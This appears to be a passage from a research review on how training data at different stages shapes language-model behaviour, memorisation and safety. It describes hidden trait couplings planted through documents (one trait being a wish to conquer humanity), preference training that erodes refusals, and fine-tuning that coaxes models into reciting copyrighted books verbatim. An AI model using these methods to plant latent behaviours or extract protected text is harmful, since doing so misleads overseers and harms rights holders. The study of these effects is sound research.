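Most of the effect of the documents about well-behaved AI remained after post-training. On the article questions, the documents lowered the rate at which models chose the misaligned option by 36 points before post-training and by 22 to 29 points afterwards, depending on the instructions at the start of the prompt. The models trained on these documents scored two to four points lower on average across seven general benchmarks, but reduced ability cannot explain the result, because a model that answered at random would choose the misaligned option half the time.

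The same fact weakens the other comparisons, because the unfiltered model's 45% and the misalignment model's 51% are both close to chance. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to favour one answer position, so some of its misaligned choices may reflect confusion about the task. Tice and colleagues trained each variant only once, at a cost of about $35,000, and their error bars cover only differences between prompts. Variation between training runs could therefore explain the six-point gap between these two models, though probably not a gap of 36 points.

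The misalignment model also ended up better behaved than the unfiltered one, which is puzzling. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can correct a bad behaviour more easily if the model has already learned to represent it. But when they added the misalignment documents only during midtraining, or only in a final billion tokens of continued pretraining, the rate on article questions rose to 67% and 73% respectively, and both were still 47% after post-training. The explanation would have to account for this difference too, and nobody has tested it.

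Late documents had the strongest immediate effect in both directions, much as recent passages do within pretraining. Adding 500 million tokens of alignment documents at the end of training cut the rate to 1%, but it rose to 14% after post-training. Spreading eleven times as many tokens throughout training gave a rate of 9% before post-training and 12% after. A developer could therefore get most of the lasting benefit from a small amount of late training.

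### Remembered documents or a general tendency

Results on the textbook questions suggest that the alignment model answered well because it had learned that AI systems generally choose the safe option, rather than because it remembered documents about particular scenarios. The rate fell by 34 points on these questions, nearly as much as on the article questions, although no documents described the textbook scenarios.

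The tendency seems limited, though. The documents made little difference to the models' scores on the "Big Five" personality traits, such as openness and extraversion. In a separate experiment, Tice and colleagues added hundreds of millions of tokens of stories about kind and loyal AI companions to midtraining, but these worked much less well than the documents modelled on the test scenarios. The model may have learned a rule about what an AI does in a certain type of safety dilemma, which would be broader than remembering a scenario but narrower than acquiring a better character.

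The textbook questions are an imperfect control, because the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same format and many of them concern the same risks. A more informative experiment would include documents for a randomly chosen half of the scenarios in the training data, much as *Hubble* randomised copies of a text. Any better behaviour on those scenarios than on the rest would measure the contribution of remembered content, while improvement on the rest would measure the general shift. Leaving out a whole subject, such as every document about shutdown, would show how far that shift extends.

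Researchers could also measure the model's loss on the training documents and on documents generated in the same way but not used in training. A lower loss on the training documents would show that the model had retained them. If the model behaved no better on the scenarios it remembered best, memory of individual documents would be an unlikely cause of its behaviour.

### Similar models that respond differently to the next stage

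Two models can also behave alike after one stage and diverge in the next. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) started with a checkpoint of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had trained on 49 billion tokens. They made six copies and trained each on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of the earlier total. Two copies received ordinary web text with different filters. The other four received mathematics, educational text, discussions of how AI should behave, or safety text, which consisted of harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts.

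All six copies then trained on the same 100,000 example conversations, some of which taught them to refuse harmful requests. After this stage they differed by only about one point in refusals, instruction following and general ability. Next came preference training on 60,000 pairs of answers, which rewarded helpfulness and made every copy refuse less. Lu and colleagues compare the losses:

erosion = refusal rate before preference training − refusal rate after it

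protection = erosion with web text − erosion with the other text

| Test of harmful requests | Erosion, web text | Erosion, safety text | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The values are in percentage points. Subtracting the starting rate matters because a model could end with more refusals simply by starting with more, although the safety copy here started with slightly fewer.

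The order of the training texts mattered as well as their content. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on both safety text and web text. The copy trained on safety text last lost an average of 21 points in preference training, while the copy trained on it first lost 36, slightly more than a copy trained on web text alone. Reinforcement learning on arithmetic also affected the web copy more than the safety copy. Both learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers about equally well, but the web copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety copy's by 6.1.

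The model was probably not repeating memorised refusals, because the discussions of how AI should behave contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text but gave no consistent protection. The habit that survived was also rather crude. The safety copy refused more of the harmless requests too, and a classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were.

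The three random seeds used for each copy changed the later training stages and the evaluation, but the 500 million tokens of pretraining were not repeated, so the reported spread leaves out any variation from that stage. A similar contrast between two copies of a Pythia model makes it less likely that the result arose by chance, although those copies started with different refusal rates.

The main limit is the amount of safety text. With 500 million tokens of it, average protection was 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens of earlier training, 3.0 after 504 billion and 0.5 after 4 trillion (figures include some test prompts that overlap with the safety text). If the proportion of safety text to earlier training is what matters, the last model would need about 40 billion tokens of it to reach about 1%, as in the first case. Olmo 3's midtraining stage is larger than that, but it covers many subjects.

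### Traits that appear only after later fine-tuning

In Lu and colleagues' experiment, every copy already had the behaviour, and the upstream text affected how much of it survived. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Behavioral Couplings* that documents can also prepare a model to develop a behaviour that appears only after later training on something else.

In one experiment, researchers invented three characters with two traits each and generated 1,000 documents about each character, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and stories. They mixed the documents with ordinary web text and trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B on the mixture by next-token prediction. Then they fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the first trait.

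The second trait never appeared after training on the documents alone or fine-tuning alone, but after both stages it appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the character and the model. For example, one model was trained on documents about "Ducky" and then fine-tuned only to explain science like a playful rubber duck. Its answers also began urging users to let their friendships lapse.

Two further tests on the Qwen model show that the link was specific. In one, the fine-tuning taught a trait similar to the first, such as an interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics. In the other, there was no fine-tuning, and a prompt simply told the model to show the first trait:

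| First trait | Second trait | Second trait after fine-tuning on similar traits | Second trait after a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers owls | Prefers acacia trees | 0% and 9% | 56% |
| Likes quantum mechanics | Wants to conquer humanity | 0% and 10% | 47% |
| Explains science like a rubber duck | Discourages friendships | 0% and 4% | 45% |

Remembered content is a much better explanation here than it was for the alignment documents. No general tendency connects owls with acacia trees, and the same prompts had no such effect on a model not trained on the documents. The model must have retained the connection, though probably not from any single one of the thousand documents.

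The connection can span separate documents. Hahm and colleagues added 1,000 documents about another character, who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. Fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style alone then led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of answers, although a search of the corpus would find no document that mentions both the style and whisky.

The experiment made the connections unusually easy to learn. The instructions for writing the documents about owls and acacias stated that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree, so the training text may have taught the model when not to prefer acacias. Each rate comes from only ten questions with ten sampled answers each, and the error bars include variation between sampled answers but not between training runs. It is not known whether such connections form from the scattered descriptions in a real pretraining corpus.

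Unlearning the second trait before the fine-tuning reduced it to 0% for all three characters, but a developer would first have to know which trait to remove. Reading the later training data may not help much. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), machine-learning researchers predicted the side effect of ordinary-looking fine-tuning data in 63% of trials, compared with 50% by guessing.

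### The same text in pretraining and fine-tuning

Developers can also train a model on the same text in more than one stage. In March 2026, researchers compared two ways of specialising a 1-billion-parameter model in music notation, chemistry or mathematical proofs, using about 300 million tokens of text for each subject. One model trained on this text only in fine-tuning. The other also trained on it throughout pretraining, where it made up as much as 5% of the 200 billion tokens. At 5%, the model went through the text about 33 times.

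After fine-tuning, the models with early exposure had a lower loss on unseen text from the same field, by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. They had also forgotten less of the general text. These models trained on the specialised text in both stages, so the comparison measures the benefit of adding early exposure.

A model that had already gone through the music 33 times in pretraining memorised it less in fine-tuning than a model that was new to it. At the same loss on the training pieces, it had a lower loss on unseen pieces, and the gap between these two losses measures average memorisation. More of what it had learned therefore applied to music in general. The other text in each pretraining batch probably kept it from fitting the music too closely.

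*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) examines the two stages for individual sequences, some of them from emails of the energy company Enron. How a model learned a sequence during fine-tuning was related to the sequence's overlap with the pretraining data, while whether it memorised the sequence word for word was related to repetition within the fine-tuning data. Among sequences that the model learned in the same way, the memorised ones shared far more short strings with other fine-tuning texts. Many of the emails contain the same headers and disclaimers, so near-duplicates probably contributed to memorisation here too.

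### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Developers often release a base model and a fine-tuned version without the fine-tuning data. Anyone with both models can look for clues to those data by measuring how much the loss on a text t fell:

D(t) = L(t, before fine-tuning) − L(t, after fine-tuning)

A large positive value suggests that the fine-tuning data contained something like t. Researchers call the method perplexity differencing because they often report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. The scored texts can come from any collection or from the fine-tuned model's own output.

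Suppose the loss on a furniture shop's delivery message falls from 3.4 to 1.9 nats per token after training on new data, while the loss on a weather report falls from 2.8 to 2.7. The new data probably included messages to customers. If the loss on an airline's message falls from 3.3 to 2.0, most of the furniture message's fall reflects customer service in general, and at most 0.2 of the 1.5 nats is specific to furniture. Even a large fall does not establish that the message itself was in the data. Testing that would require comparing it with decoys, such as the same message with a different order number.

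*Diff Mining* (2026) applies the idea to single tokens by comparing the two models' scores for possible next tokens. The experiments mixed up to twice as much pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, which makes the subject harder to detect. At every mixing ratio, the method identified the subject better than an earlier method that compares internal activations.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that the earlier method detected the subject of the fine-tuning in 33 test models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, even when the models were processing unrelated text. But the paper warns that the traces of fine-tuning are artificially strong in these models, because each had trained on one narrow subject. Ordinary post-training covers many subjects and should leave weaker traces. *The Model Organism Lottery*, by Szablewski, Fornasiere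 and colleagues, likewise reports that how easy a hidden behaviour is to discover depends strongly on how researchers trained the model to have it.

Loss differences could complement tests of behaviour. The six copies that Lu and colleagues compared might well have had different losses on safety text even though they gave similar answers, but such a difference would not have predicted how the next training stage would affect refusals.

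### Verbatim recall after harmless fine-tuning

After post-training, a model often stops reciting text that is still stored in its parameters. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that Meditron-7B, a medical model, reproduced nearly as much of the clinical guidelines and research abstracts it was trained on after fine-tuning as before. Barmina and colleagues found a similarly small decline after continued pretraining on Danish.

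In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuning could restore recall in assistants that normally avoid reciting books. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on Haruki Murakami's novels to expand plot summaries into passages. They then gave the models summaries of books by 32 other authors and drew 100 samples for each passage. The longest exact match was more than 460 words long. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had never matched more than 26 words in a row.

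Murakami's novels do not contain these passages, so the models must have learned them earlier. Cooper rejects the study's main measure but accepts the long matches as genuine and considers it well established that fine-tuning can reveal earlier memorisation. The disputed measure, which counts matches as short as five words, gave an average coverage of 48.5% for the other authors' books after training on Murakami.

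Most of that coverage consists of short matches. Liu and colleagues found that 77% of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words and only 5.6% were in matches of 50 or more. Books also vary widely around the average. GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in matches of at least 50 words, which is strong evidence of memorisation. By contrast, Cooper counted 24 book-model combinations with coverage of 20% to 51% but no match longer than 20 words between a sample and its own passage.

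Liu and colleagues estimated how much coverage to expect by chance by comparing books with passages that the fine-tuned models had written for unrelated books. The average was 11.1%. This baseline accounts for common phrases, but not for names and wording supplied by a book's own summary, because the passages were written from summaries of other books. The researchers also found almost no correlation between a summary's overlap with the original passage and the length of the longest match. That helps to rule out the summaries as the source of the long matches, but does little to rule them out as the source of the many short ones.

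The effect depended on the fine-tuning text. For Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, training on Virginia Woolf's out-of-copyright novels worked about as well as training on Murakami. Simple model-written stories worked much less well. In GPT-4o they raised coverage from 6.3% to 19.4%, but the longest match stayed at 18 words. Liu and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning text has to resemble text from pretraining. However, real novels also differ from simple stories in style and difficulty. Gemini also still produced a 64-word match after training on the stories, and DeepSeek a 90-word match. Newly written literary fiction would be a better control, because it would resemble the novels but not be in the pretraining data.

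The clearest comparison across stages uses Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta released both the base model and the assistant. Coverage reached 92% in the base model, with matches of up to 2,680 words. In the assistant, it was 10.5% to 24.5%, depending on the book, not far above the chance estimate. Fine-tuning the assistant on Murakami raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The exact percentages have the same weakness as before, but the pattern strongly suggests that post-training had suppressed the recitation while leaving much of the text stored in the model.

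Further training does not always restore a model's recall of text. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, recall of the partly learned image canaries stayed at zero.
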